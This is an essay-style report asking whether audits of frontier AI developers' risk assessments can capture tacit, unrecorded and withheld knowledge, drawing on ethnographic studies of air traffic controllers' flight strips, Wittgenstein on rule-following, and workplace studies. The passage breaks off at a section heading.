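# Whether audits of frontier AI developers can capture tacit, situated knowledge of risk

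## Procedures, risk assessments and audits: the question explained

Companies that build the most capable AI models now publish assessments of the harm those models might do, and outside organisations have begun to check these assessments. Writing and checking them both depend partly on the judgement of people who work with the models every day. Researchers have found that people in older safety-critical trades, such as air traffic control, keep the work safe partly through local habits that no procedure records. If AI laboratories also rely on such habits, an auditor who reads only the documents will miss them, and it matters what kind of knowledge is lost and whether anyone can recover it.

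At the Athis Mons control centre near Paris, controllers usually work in twos or threes. The radar controller talks to the pilots. The planning controller beside him takes in new flights, coordinates them with neighbouring sectors, and makes sure he knows about upcoming problems. Mackay spent four months with one team there and describes in *Is Paper Safer?* how the planning controller does this. Every flight has a paper strip. If a new flight does not concern him yet, she keeps its strip on her side, outside his field of view. If he should deal with it soon, she moves the strip to the edge of his vision. She lays an urgent strip on top of the board in front of him, and if something cannot wait at all, she leans into his space. She can hear his radio calls and see him write, so she knows how busy he is, and he may leave the strip alone until he has attention to spare.

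American controllers have a similar written duty. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Section 10. Team Position Responsibilities*, the second controller on a team must tell the radar controller immediately after accepting or starting a handover of an aircraft. The passage doesn't specify how, which leaves the method to the team. The FAA knew that controllers communicate without speaking, since a note elsewhere describes control information on a strip as "an important nonverbal communications tool".

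### Tacit, unrecorded and withheld knowledge

Much of what the planning controller knows probably isn't tacit. Mackay found the qualified controllers at Athis Mons unusually articulate about their work, which she attributed to their constant teaching of apprentices. A controller could very likely explain why she left a strip at the edge of the desk. This is unrecorded knowledge, meaning that people could state it if asked, but no document contained it before Mackay's.

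Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people show in what they do but have not put, or cannot put, fully into words. Mackay watched students try to push a fourteenth strip into a column that holds thirteen while they were looking at the radar. Qualified controllers never did this. They seem to keep count through handling the strips, and telling a student this would not pass on the ability.

Withheld knowledge is knowledge that someone inside an organisation has stated or recorded but that the organisation keeps from an auditor or the public. Crabtree, McGarry and Urquhart (2024) encountered this when they sought to talk with people who develop and regulate AI systems for *AI and the Iterable Epistopics of Risk*. They report that practitioners discuss risk candidly among themselves all the time, but many of their project partners would not do so on the record. A medical device company that did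 agree made the researchers sign a non-disclosure agreement and approved their account before they could use it.

Unrecorded, withheld and tacit knowledge need different remedies. An auditor can get unrecorded knowledge by asking for it and writing down the answer. Getting withheld knowledge requires rights of access, confidentiality terms, some protection for employees who talk, and perhaps a law. It is much less clear what works for tacit knowledge, and the candidates, such as specialised interviewing or spending a long time where the work is done, cost much more than a list of questions.

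Confusing tacit knowledge with undisclosed documents can lead an auditor to use the wrong method. A company could describe the contents of a file it would rather not share as seasoned judgement, and an auditor who believed this would arrange interviews when he needed a contractual right to see the file. An auditor could also make the opposite mistake and keep requesting documents from people who have already handed over all they have.

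There are also things that nobody in the organisation knows. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier (an automatic filter) that it had not noticed earlier. Interviewing staff midway through those months would not have revealed the gap, but a test might have.

### The chain from practice to public report

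People who work with aircraft, patients or AI models learn about the risks through practice. Somebody then has to draw out that knowledge, either by elicitation (interviews, surveys and guided recall) or by observation (watching the work as it happens). What they learn goes into a written assessment, an auditor examines the assessment, and some version of the findings reaches the public. Knowledge can be lost at each step, and the early losses are the hardest to notice later, because an auditor who sees only the finished document cannot tell what its writers never learned.

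Researchers can combine elicitation and observation. Mackay spent six weeks watching the controllers and chatting with them before she began to film, and afterwards showed them edited clips to see whether they agreed with her interpretation of their work.

The chain always starts with situated practice, the way people do a task in a particular place with its own tools and circumstances. Ethnomethodology, a branch of sociology, studies the methods people use to make such activities orderly and understandable to each other. Harold Garfinkel coined the name in the 1950s after listening to tapes of jurors who, though not scientists, were working out among themselves what counted as fact, opinion and adequate evidence. The field has since inspired many workplace studies, which are detailed observational accounts of how people use tools to get work done in a real setting.

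### What a developer's risk assessment decides

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the frontier as systems no more than a year behind the best, and includes companies that substantially extend an existing model as well as those that train one from scratch.

A frontier AI developer's risk assessment is its reasoned judgement, usually written, of how likely and how severe the harms from its models are. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows the standard scheme, in which risk management runs from planning through identification, analysis and evaluation to mitigation. Assessment covers the middle three stages: finding the ways things could go wrong, estimating how probable and how bad they are, and deciding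 whether the result is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues also find that frontier AI lacks a stable scientific consensus because the technology changes so fast. AI developers have fewer settled methods to rely on than an engineer assessing a bridge, and they make up much of the difference with judgement.

If a company keeps to its safety policy, its risk assessment determines whether it releases a model, releases it with restrictions, or withholds it. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, compared the safety policies of twelve AI companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk and the company must add protections. Nine name conditions under which they would stop a planned release, and eight name conditions for halting development itself.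 OpenAI, for example, commits to not deploying a model that reaches its "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. These commitments began as voluntary promises, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework that covers how they set and assess their thresholds.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is an example of a risk assessment. Its section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, presents eight numbered claims with sub-claims, followed by a list of limitations and an overall verdict. The company grades many of the claims in words. For example, it calls severe and pervasive undetected misalignment "very unlikely", and gives its experience with earlier models as one of the reasons. That grade is a judgment, based on tests and monitoring data but also on the views of people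 who have worked with these systems for a long time and have a sense of how they behave.

An impact assessment, by contrast, is a structured account of the effects an AI system may have on people in the setting where they meet it, such as a hospital ward. Crabtree and colleagues group impact assessments with ethical frameworks, standards and regulations as a "general calculus" for risk, because they direct attention to the same features, such as the provenance and quality of data, whatever the setting. They argue that managing risk also depends on everyday situated practices that such frameworks leave out. Their evidence comes from about five hours of conversation with five people. They defend the small sample by saying that insight, not numbers, matters in qualitative research. That is a fair defence for showing that a kind of risk exists, but less so for showing how common it is.

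### Auditing an assessment and testing a model

An audit is an examination of an organisation's claims and practices against evidence and stated criteria, by someone who did not make those claims. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of frontier AI developers to verify what a developer says about safety and security and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. They want auditors to have deep access to non-public information, including interviews with staff, and they propose four levels of assurance based on how much the auditor has to take on trust. They want to audit the whole organisation because risk also comes from hardware and from how a company governs itself, so a sound test of one model can still lead to a wrong conclusion about the company.

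Testing a model shows what it can do. METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days before release, ran a few of its own tasks, and looked at scores on 212 benchmarks that Anthropic supplied. Even in this evaluation, some of the evidence came from people. Anthropic answered a questionnaire, and METR interviewed an Anthropic employee.

An audit of a risk assessment checks whether the developer's reasoning is sound. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but judged the evidence in the report inadequate to establish it. The weak points included a survey of Anthropic's staff on how they used the model. METR would likely have disagreed based on the report alone, but other evidence persuaded it, including its own tests and the absence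 of public reports that the model had automated any key field. An assessment can therefore fail an audit even when its conclusion is correct, and testing only the model would not have shown that the report's evidence was inadequate.

How much auditors can see of the work behind a risk assessment varies a lot. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked solely from the internal version of the August report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. For an earlier review, METR had asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions about specific parts of a report and had seen a draft of the company's internal review, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Auditors ordinarily get at unrecorded knowledge by asking questions like these. In METR's *Frontier Risk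 Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the organisation itself assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Because METR wrote that assessment, someone else would have to audit it.

At the last link, from audit to public report, information may be redacted, or removed before publication. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It reviewed performance data and employee surveys and, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), interviewed roughly 15 employees. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions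 and whether its findings depended on them.

The developer's own report also changed before publication, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) shows by comparing the public and private versions from August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The missing caveat was withheld knowledge in the strict sense, because Anthropic's staff had already put it into words. Better interviewing was therefore irrelevant, and the caveat came to light because an outsider had access to the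 private text.

### Two workplaces and three possible answers

Most of these examples come from the developer's own laboratory, where researchers and safety staff build models, test them and argue about what the results mean. The other workplace is wherever people use the finished system, such as a clinic or a control room. *Back to the Future* (Domogala, 2024) reports that by 2024 the European programme SESAR was spending millions of euros on an AI assistant to help air traffic controllers resolve conflicts between aircraft. The controllers who would work with such an assistant know things about their control room that no one at an AI company knows.

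An audit of the developer does not reach the nurses or controllers who work where its models are deployed. Brundage and colleagues exclude companies that only deploy others' models from their proposal, and say that high-risk uses need separate assessments specific to the sector and setting. Laboratory staff whose knowledge is hard to record at least share an employer with the people who write the risk report, while a nurse or controller may be several contracts away from anyone who writes such a report.

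In both places, the open question is what happens to the tacit knowledge. The optimistic answer is that, with the right questions, experts can put into words much of what they have never said, and an auditor can then check it like any other evidence. A second answer is that an outsider can learn it only by being present for weeks or months while the work goes on. An audit by document and interview would then be incomplete however well the auditors did it, which would be a reason to place observers inside laboratories and clinics. The third answer is that writing the knowledge down causes the problem, especially when an inspector will read the text. Either the text leaves out the circumstances that made sense of the practice, or people start to shape the record, and perhaps the work, to suit the reader.

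Each answer calls for different evidence. Elicitation gains support if interviews produce knowledge that experts had not volunteered and that others can then use. The case for presence grows stronger if observers keep seeing things that interviews missed. Testing the claim about writing requires comparing what people did with what the record shows. The answers are also compatible. An interviewer might draw out a researcher's unease about a model, and the risk report might still describe the risk only as "somewhat unlikely".

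## How air traffic controllers make written procedures work

For decades, engineers tried to replace the paper strips that air traffic controllers keep beside their radar screens, but controllers rejected most of the replacements. Sociologists and computer scientists went into the control rooms partly to find out why. They produced some of the most detailed accounts of how people keep a dangerous job safe, but disagreed about whether a computer could serve the same purposes as the strips.

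### The sector, the radar and the strip

En route controllers manage aircraft that have climbed away from one airport and are not yet approaching the next. Each sector of airspace has a small team responsible for it. In Britain around 1990, a team usually had two controllers, two assistants and a chief. They worked around a suite, a group of desks with radar screens, radio and telephone lines to neighbouring sectors. Controllers have to make decisions while the traffic keeps moving. *Designing with Ethnography*, a draft paper from Lancaster University, points out that they cannot park an aircraft, and that even one circling in a holding pattern is still part of the traffic they have to manage.

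The radar shows each aircraft's current position, identity and height, but much less about what will happen in ten minutes. Controllers looked ahead using flight progress strips, which in Britain were about eight inches long and one inch wide. Sommerville, Bentley and colleagues report in *Cooperative Systems Design* that a computer printed the strips 40 minutes before an aircraft entered the sector. An aircraft might cross the sector in ten minutes, so the strips gave the team most of its warning.

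Mackay reproduces a strip from Athis Mons for an Air France flight to Orly. The printed part gives the flight number, the radar code, the aircraft type (a Boeing 737), its speed, the height the pilot asked for (31,000 feet), and four radio beacons along the route with an estimated time for each, from 13:13 to 13:31. The controller has added the rest by hand. He has circled the code for Orly so that anyone glancing down the column can pick out the aircraft that are about to descend there. He has also written a new height, 25,000 feet, with a downward arrow as a reminder that the aircraft is descending. Controllers underline each new height once the pilot has agreed to it, and the underlined figure is the legal record of the agreement. A "V" over the last beacon means the pilot may fly straight there and skip the two in between. Pilots often ask for such short cuts to save time, but the short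 cuts make a collision more likely because routes cross and carry traffic in both directions.

Each member of a British team wrote in a different colour and crossed out old values instead of erasing them. *Artifact as an Audit Trail*, a short summary of the Lancaster findings, explains that a controller could tell from a single strip how a flight had reached its present situation and who had changed what.

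Colleagues also read the position of the strips. In Britain the "live" strips, for aircraft the controller was or would soon be responsible for, stood in a rack in front of him. "Pending" strips to the side showed what was coming, and another group showed aircraft at their last reporting point. Controllers sorted the live strips under the points that each flight would pass, and then by time, height or likely conflict, as they preferred. To draw attention to a flight, someone would pull its strip partly out of the rack at an angle, which they called "cocking out". This worked because the racks happened to hold a strip in that position. Paris controllers slid strips to the left or right in their holders and put the strips of two conflicting aircraft next to each other. At Bordeaux, where the strips had no holders, the planning controller slid them across a stepped table towards the radar controller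 as the aircraft advanced, and people talked of the board "getting yellow" when traffic was heavy.

After a flight has gone, the handwriting remains on its paper strip, but the strip's angle and position are lost. An investigator with old strips could therefore reconstruct most of the decisions, but few of the signals that helped the team make them.

### The Lancaster studies

The Lancaster sociologists began their first study in the late 1980s. It was officially about automation, but Hughes later wrote in *Of Ethnography, Ethnomethodology and Workplace Studies* that he and his colleagues, among them Dan Shapiro and Richard Harper, really wanted to understand how people follow rules in real time. For a second study, Dave Randall took over the fieldwork from Harper, and computer scientists including Bentley and Sommerville joined to build software from what Randall saw.

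British controllers had to apply the *Manual of Air Traffic Services*, which set out routes, the required separation between aircraft and the procedures for communicating. *Designing with Ethnography* reports that these rules did not specify how to accomplish the work, and no rule can fully specify its own application. The manual could not determine in advance what a controller with a dozen aircraft should do next. The rules were still essential, because controllers learned from them what to look for. Someone who knows the separation requirement can see that two strips with the same height and nearly the same time indicate a problem, which a visitor would not notice.

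Hughes describes much of the decision-making as buying time. Controllers limited the work of coordinating with adjacent sectors and saved their attention for the more troublesome flights. Psychologists of the period were trying to model the thinking of a single controller, which the Lancaster group thought overlooked the team. The group used the term "working division of labour" for how people actually share tasks from minute to minute, whatever their job descriptions say. An assistant's formal duty was mainly to prepare and check strips, but in practice he also watched what the controller was busy with and worked out suitable routes and heights for the next arrivals.

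Sommerville and colleagues list three uses of the strips. Controllers worked on the strips, and moving them around helped controllers keep a picture of the traffic in mind. They also used the strips to plan before the aircraft arrived. Finally, the board was a shared memory that let anyone on the team check anyone else's decisions.

Getting this knowledge into software was slow. The programmers had hoped for a list of the core activities of air traffic control, without the details specific to paper. After more than a year, both sides accepted that fieldwork would not supply one, and the sociologists doubted that such a list could be more than a superficial summary. A series of debriefings worked better. The programmers questioned the fieldworker about his notes, found that he could not answer everything, and sent him back to the control room to look again. When they had a prototype, he stood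 in for a controller in the first trial. Some of what he had learned therefore reached the software because he was there to object. *From ethnographic record to system design* (Hughes, Randall and Shapiro, 1992) likewise describes the ethnographer as a "bridge" between users and designers, though one with limits.

Sommerville and colleagues suspect that conventional analysis, which breaks work into separate tasks, would have missed the patterns of cooperation that the sociologists found. They may well be right, but they did not run a conventional analysis for comparison, so we can't tell from the project how much the months of observation added. *Designing with Ethnography* acknowledges this, and calls confidence in the method's value for design "as much a matter of faith as it is backed up by evidence". The fieldworkers also observed only ordinary days. They never saw an accident, a terrorist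 incident or the onset of very severe weather, which are the kinds of events that a risk assessment is mostly concerned with.

### Four months in Paris and eight control rooms

Mackay studied a narrower subject, the strips themselves, and recorded it in more detail. She followed one team of fifteen controllers, a third of them students, including on nights and weekends. She took timed notes on more than 100 hours of work and filmed almost 50 of those hours.

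She paid particular attention to what controllers did with their hands. Controllers check every aircraft in turn, first on the radar and then on the strips, whether they have one aircraft or two dozen. Several told her that they distrusted tools that would remove this routine at busy times, because they feared it would then be too easy to stop paying attention at quiet times. Taking a new strip from the printer and fitting it into a holder makes a controller take note of the flight. Most controllers who take over a position touch every strip and move some of them. They rarely need more than a minute before they start directing traffic, and the colleague they have relieved stays nearby for about five more minutes in case of trouble.

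In light or moderate traffic, team members without a position to run stood around and chatted near those who were working. A visiting American pilot concluded that French controllers had a relaxed life. Mackay noticed that the team members who were chatting would stop in mid-sentence, pick up a telephone or deal with a problem at the next desk, and then finish the sentence up to half an hour later. When she remarked on it, a senior controller explained that they did this deliberately, as continuous training in handling interruptions. A single question was enough to get this unrecorded knowledge, but Mackay could ask it only because she had seen the habit, and a questionnaire sent from outside is unlikely to have included it.

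She also writes that controllers constantly break the official rules, because they have to move more traffic and also prevent every accident. One controller claimed that a strike in which everybody followed the rules exactly could cut traffic by half or more. The evidence is weaker here, since this is one man's estimate and controllers have an interest in believing it. But if it is even roughly right, controllers could not have handled the traffic they did by following the written procedures exactly.

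Mackay then visited seven other control rooms in France and the Netherlands, for between a few hours and two days each. At Maastricht her host, who was not a controller, told her that the controllers had moved from paper to electronic strips. In fact the controllers ignored the electronic strips, and told her they were useless because they arranged themselves automatically. Every controller also wrote notes on a pad made from the backs of old flight strips. At the Amsterdam approach centre another host said that controllers never wrote on strips any more, but gave her about 50 used ones, and four out of five had handwriting on them.

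The hosts didn't know, and neither seems to have been hiding anything. A visitor who interviewed only them would have recorded a false account in good faith. The Maastricht controllers gave the true one as soon as somebody asked, so the episode is as much a lesson about whom to interview as about the weakness of interviews. The one exception to the general neglect of the electronic strips in those two days was a student taking his qualification test. An inspector who came only for the tests would have seen the system working as its designers intended.

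Traffic conditions differ between control rooms, so Maastricht does not prove that every control room needs paper. Aircraft there crossed a sector in two to five minutes, traffic was one-way and controllers had little need to plan, whereas aircraft over Paris stayed for 25 minutes or more. Firmer evidence that strip use depends on local conditions came later from the United States. *The Use of Flight Progress Strips While Working Live Traffic* (Durso, Batsakes and colleagues, 2004) reports what it describes as the first quantitative observations of strip use in live operations. Strip use was similar in a variety of situations, but some uses changed with altitude, staffing and how the team cooperated.

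### Overhearing on the London Underground

Christian Heath and Paul Luff found similar habits outside air traffic control, in the room that ran the Bakerloo line of the London Underground. AcaWiki's *Collaborative Activity and Technological Design* summarises their 1991 paper. A line controller kept the trains to the timetable and managed the gaps between them. The divisional information assistant sat beside him and made announcements to passengers. Their formal roles were quite different, and neither person's job was to listen to the other.

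When the controller called a driver, the assistant overheard and could infer what was happening on the line and what passengers needed to know. When the controller reworked the timetable after a disruption, he muttered the numbers, which let the assistant follow the change without being interrupted by a briefing. In one episode the controller was on the telephone and missed a crisis. The assistant looked rapidly back and forth between the line diagram and a monitor, trying to draw the controller's eye to the trouble without breaking in or making the decision for him.

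Heath and Luff argue that the two men could read each other's cues because they shared the history of that day, including earlier crises and changes to the timetable. Shared screens were not enough. An outsider who visits for an afternoon can see such a glance, and even film it, and still not know what it was about.

*Collaboration and control* (Heath and Luff, 1992) calls such practices tacit, although the controller could perhaps have explained why he muttered. Knowing when a colleague's glance matters is a better candidate for tacit knowledge.

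Heath and Luff warned that giving each person a separate display would weaken the signal, because colleagues could no longer see what the others were looking at. They also proposed an electronic timetable that staff could mark with a pen, so that everyone using it would receive the changes at once. They evidently thought designers could carry at least some of the practice over to a new medium.

### Two aircraft on converging paths

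This example combines details that the Lancaster and Paris researchers recorded separately. Two airliners are flying at the same height on crossing routes, due over the same beacon within a minute of each other. The written rule requires the controller to keep them a set minimum distance apart, but it doesn't specify which aircraft to move, in which direction or how soon.

An assistant is the first to notice, from the strips alone, that two airliners are on conflicting headings, long before the radar picture looks worrying. He cocks both strips so that they stick out of the rack. The controller sees them but leaves the airliners on those headings for now, because she needs a piece of airspace to solve another conflict. *Designing with Ethnography* reports that controllers did this deliberately, mainly to free airspace for other problems, and knew that they would act shortly. Because the strips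 stick out, she is reminded that the conflict is unresolved, and the rest of the team knows to keep an eye on it.

The control room also has a conflict alert, a program that warns when aircraft are heading too close to each other. The British version gave many unnecessary warnings because it could not distinguish a conflict that a controller had chosen to leave for two minutes from one she had overlooked. Hughes recalls that controllers refused to use such alerts. But *Designing with Ethnography*, a draft written much nearer the events, reports that after some misgivings most had come to accept the system because it was an important backup. Opinion may have softened between the two studies.

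When the controller is ready, the rule leaves her a choice. Mackay found that Paris controllers prefer to avoid changing an aircraft's height, while at Reims colleagues admire a well-judged change. Suppose she sends one airliner up. She writes the new height as she speaks, and marks the strip again when the pilot acknowledges. Her colleagues can then check the radar to see whether the two aircraft will pass as far apart as the strips show they should, say 2,000 feet. *Multiple Representations of Information*, another summary of the Lancaster work, treats this comparison as essential.

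The strip now holds good evidence that the team complied with the rule, but none about the two minutes of waiting, which took the most skill and carried the most risk. If the controller had forgotten the conflict, the handwriting on both strips during those minutes would have been no different.

### Controllers who worked without strips

If the strips matter as much as these studies suggest, controllers should do worse without them. Albright, Truitt and colleagues tested this with twenty controllers at the Atlanta en route centre (*How Controllers Compensate for the Lack of Flight Progress Strips*, 1996). Each controller worked two simulated 25-minute traffic scenarios, one with strips and one with only a notepad. An expert rated their performance and counted the actions still outstanding at the end, and the controllers rated their own workload.

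Neither performance nor workload differed significantly. Without strips, controllers called up flight plans on the computer about 22 times per session, compared with 6 times when they had strips. They also watched the radar for 19 of the 25 minutes instead of 14. The only clear drawback was slower responses to pilots' requests, which took 35 seconds on average to grant instead of 24. Eleven of the twenty controllers preferred the notepad, and only one said it would be impossible to do without strips.

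An earlier experiment by the same research group had similar results. Instructors who could read a reduced strip but not write on it or move it did as well as those with normal strips, and they granted requests sooner. Human-factors researchers had feared that controllers would remember less if they stopped handling the strips, but these results suggest otherwise, at least over short periods. They also give a reason not to rely on what controllers say about their own work. Several controllers in Atlanta felt that they had less time for the radar without strips, but they spent nearly five minutes more on it.

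The experiment provides much less evidence about teamwork, because each controller worked alone. At American centres, a second controller, the D-side, often sits beside the one who talks to the pilots. AVweb's *Say Again? #42*, written by a controller, reports that this position had developed differently at Atlanta than elsewhere, and that people who transferred there were sometimes mystified by it. The simulation therefore left out a role shaped by a good deal of local practice. Of the seven participants who found something unusual about the scenarios, four named the missing D-side. Coordination was also the weakest item on the expert's rating form, with only five of the twenty controllers rated satisfactory when they had strips and six when they did not. Because coordination was poor in both conditions, the experiment provides little evidence about whether strips help people coordinate.

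Albright and colleagues conclude that the work saved by not marking strips appears to outweigh the harm of losing them. That goes a little beyond their data, since the workload ratings did not fall significantly, and a study of twenty people could miss a modest difference in either direction. They call for tests in other kinds of sector and over longer periods. Their result is still important because the controllers adapted without anyone analysing what the strips did and building a substitute. Once the strips were gone, they worked out within minutes how to get the information from their remaining equipment, so practice of this kind can move to another tool without being written down first.

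### The Copenhagen study

In *The Coordinative Functions of Flight Strips*, Berndtsson and Normark (1999) studied teamwork at the Copenhagen control centre a few years before a more automated system was due to arrive in 2003. People there worked in separate places and coordinated mainly through a flight plan database, paper strips and closed-circuit television. They examined what function each of the three served in coordination. They concluded that further computerisation could succeed if the new system properly preserved those functions, although earlier researchers had been sceptical.

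This was a forecast, made before the new system existed, but it usefully shifts the question from the paper strip to its functions. Without paper, a computer could perhaps still let a colleague see that someone has dealt with a flight. The Lancaster group was closer to this position than its reputation suggests. *Designing with Ethnography* also expects an electronic strip, and asks that the system draw the controller's attention to any automatic change and let her acknowledge that she has seen it. Mackay was more doubtful and proposed connecting the paper strips to the computer, so that controllers could keep handling them and gain new functions gradually.

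The disagreement is over how complete a list of functions can be, since a designer can preserve only what somebody has noticed. Mackay writes that the strips undoubtedly had safety benefits and risks that she had not seen, and *Designing with Ethnography* argues that any such study is certain to be incomplete, however long it lasts. Both are surely right, but an incomplete list makes a design fail only if users cannot repair the gaps themselves, and the Atlanta controllers repaired several within half an hour. Gaps in what people communicate to each other are probably harder to repair, because no one person can see everything that is missing.

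### What happened as electronic strips spread

Control rooms have been replacing paper strips for practical reasons. The reference article *Flight Progress Strips* notes that a paper strip cannot feed information to other systems, colleagues elsewhere learn of a change only if someone tells them, and handwriting can be illegible. These faults mattered more as traffic grew. In 2017 the British air traffic company NATS was replacing paper with a digital tool, EXCDS, in the room that controls the airspace around London. NATS's *Replacing paper strips with digital* (2017) says the company had to manage the change very carefully so that controllers could still work quickly and accurately. The supplier Frequentis reports that its electronic strips have replaced paper in the tower at Amsterdam Schiphol, one of the rooms Mackay visited.

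The change is not universal. At a 2024 trade exhibition in Geneva full of digital tools, Domogala came across a small stand still promoting paper strips in plastic holders.

Huber, Gramlich and Grundgeiger (2020), in *From Paper Flight Strips to Digital Strip Systems*, knew of no earlier study that had checked the old predictions. They observed and questioned controllers working with digital strips, which had by then replaced paper in European centres for lower airspace. Documentation had become faster, but the radio load, which may be the tighter constraint, remained high. Controllers still picked up information from radio exchanges that no display gave them, combined it with cues from several screens, and sometimes made decisions that went beyond the standard protocol. Huber and colleagues also distinguish "standard advocates" from "tinkerers" by how they operated the new system.

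Mackay had warned that radical change to practices built up over 50 years would almost certainly miss hidden safety factors and would probably lead to dangerous, perhaps fatal, situations. The strong form of that warning has not held up well, since European centres now routinely use digital strips. This may be because later designers learned from the studies of paper strips, or because controllers made up for whatever the designers missed, as their colleagues in Atlanta did. Observation and interviews with today's controllers cannot separate these explanations or show whether safety margins have widened or narrowed, but they do show that unwritten practice did not disappear with the paper. An inspector who had learned everything about strips in racks would have to start again at the screens, because some of the controllers' habits there are new.

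## What makes knowledge tacit, and which kinds can be put into words

Air traffic controllers use local practice to fill the gaps in their manuals. Wittgenstein and several sociologists after him argued that no manual could be long enough to close such gaps, because no rule can fully specify how to apply it. Their argument shows that a complete procedure is impossible. People sometimes conclude that experts also cannot usefully describe their work, but that doesn't follow.

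### The argument about rules

Ludwig Wittgenstein, in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), asked what it takes to follow a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) introduces the problem with the series 2, 4, 6, 8, 10. If the rule is "add 2", then 12, 14, 16 is a correct continuation and 13, 19, 20 is not. The difficulty is to explain what makes "add 2" the rule, since the five numbers also fit countless other rules.

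The philosopher Saul Kripke sharpened the problem in 1982. In his example, a woman who has never added numbers as large as 57 works out that 68 plus 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different operation, which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. On that reading she should have answered 5. Kripke agrees that the suggestion is crazy, but every sum she had done before fits it. The first premise is therefore that no finite set of examples picks out a single rule.

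She might reply that she never guessed from examples, because she had learned a general instruction for adding. The sceptic then asks how she has always understood the words of that instruction. She can explain them only with more words, which the sceptic can also read in a deviant way. This is the second premise, and it means that no text, however long, can by itself determine what counts as following it.

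Wittgenstein stated the result as a paradox, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* quotes: "no course of action could be determined by a rule". He thought the paradox rested on a misunderstanding. He replied that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not another interpretation of it, and that this grasp shows in what people call obeying the rule or going against it from case to case. He also wrote, "I obey it blindly". People can obey a rule blindly because there is an established practice of following it.

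Philosophers still disagree about what this implies for meaning in general, but an auditor assessing procedures needs just the modest conclusion that a written rule works only among people who already know how to apply it.

The argument applies equally to every rule, a limit that its users tend to overlook. "Add 2" is as incomplete as any air traffic manual, yet hardly anyone gets it wrong. The argument therefore can't show that one procedure leaves more to local practice than another. Somebody has to observe how the procedures are used. Incomplete rules can still constrain what people do. A controller may keep two aircraft apart in many ways that aren't in the manual, but if the aircraft pass too close, everyone in the room will agree that the rule has been broken.

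### Garfinkel's exercise and the "et cetera" clause

Harold Garfinkel made a related point about ordinary talk with an exercise that Lucy Suchman describes in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), a thesis she wrote as an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Garfinkel asked his students to write down a short conversation on the left of a page, and on the right what they and their partners had understood each other to be talking about. He kept asking for more accuracy and clarity. When he finally told them to assume that he would know only what he read literally on the page, they gave up and complained that the task was impossible.

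Suchman argues that the students were adding to the list of background assumptions as they wrote it, rather than copying out a fixed stock, because each explanation raised further things to explain. She concludes that instructions can pass as complete only because they carry an unspoken "et cetera" clause, which leaves readers to do whatever else the situation plainly requires. Garfinkel thought it a mistake to call this a defect in the instructions, and compared the mistake to complaining that a building's walls block the view of what holds up the roof.

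The exercise is good evidence that complete description is impossible, but the students gave up only under Garfinkel's last condition. Until then they had been laboriously filling in the right-hand column, and much of what they wrote would presumably have helped a reader who had missed the conversation. Unlike the reader Garfinkel demanded, an auditor knows the language, has usually seen similar organisations, and can come back with a question.

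### Rules in a welfare office and an accounts office

The sociologist Don Zimmerman watched staff apply rules in a district welfare office. *Record-Keeping and the Intake Process in a Public Welfare Agency* (Zimmerman, 1969) explains that staff had to establish an applicant's need and build a case that justified their decision before they could give out public money. Zimmerman also studied the reception desk, where the rule was to assign applicants to caseworkers strictly in order. Once, when the rule helped to cause a problem, the receptionist suspended it for that case and regarded this as a reasonable solution.

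For Zimmerman, using a rule competently includes knowing when to set it aside. The receptionist could no doubt have dictated this exception for a manual, but someone would still have to judge which later problems were similar enough. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether an exception was justified, because a receptionist who made one as a favour to a friend would also call it reasonable. Zimmerman explains why exceptions are unavoidable but offers no test for telling good ones from bad.

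Accounting ought to be a harder case for this view, because accountants have unusually explicit standards for what a proper record contains. Suchman (1983), in *Office Procedure as Practical Action*, analysed one episode in an office that paid suppliers' bills. Staff normally followed seven steps, in which they matched the purchase order, the delivery record and the invoice, checked the figures, paid, and filed everything together. In this episode, an overdue invoice arrived for items 6 and 7 of an eight-item order, and the purchase order was missing. The files showed that all eight items had arrived but the office had paid only for items 3 and 8, while the supplier insisted that this invoice was the last.

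A clerk and her supervisor talked as they searched the files, until the clerk noticed that the invoice for item 8 was a second page. The tax on it was also too high for item 8 alone. The lost first page must have listed items 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the office had already paid for them. The supervisor told her to ask the supplier for the missing page and to promise payment for items 6 and 7 in return.

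None of the seven steps covers a lost page. Suchman concludes that standard procedures state "what things should come to", and not necessarily how to get there. She offers this single episode as suggestive. But the clerk's reasoning, which no procedure contained, was easy to state, and the clerk explained it aloud while being tape-recorded. A gap in a rule may be permanent even though the knowledge used to fill it on a given day can be put into words and simply hasn't been written down.

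### Plans as resources

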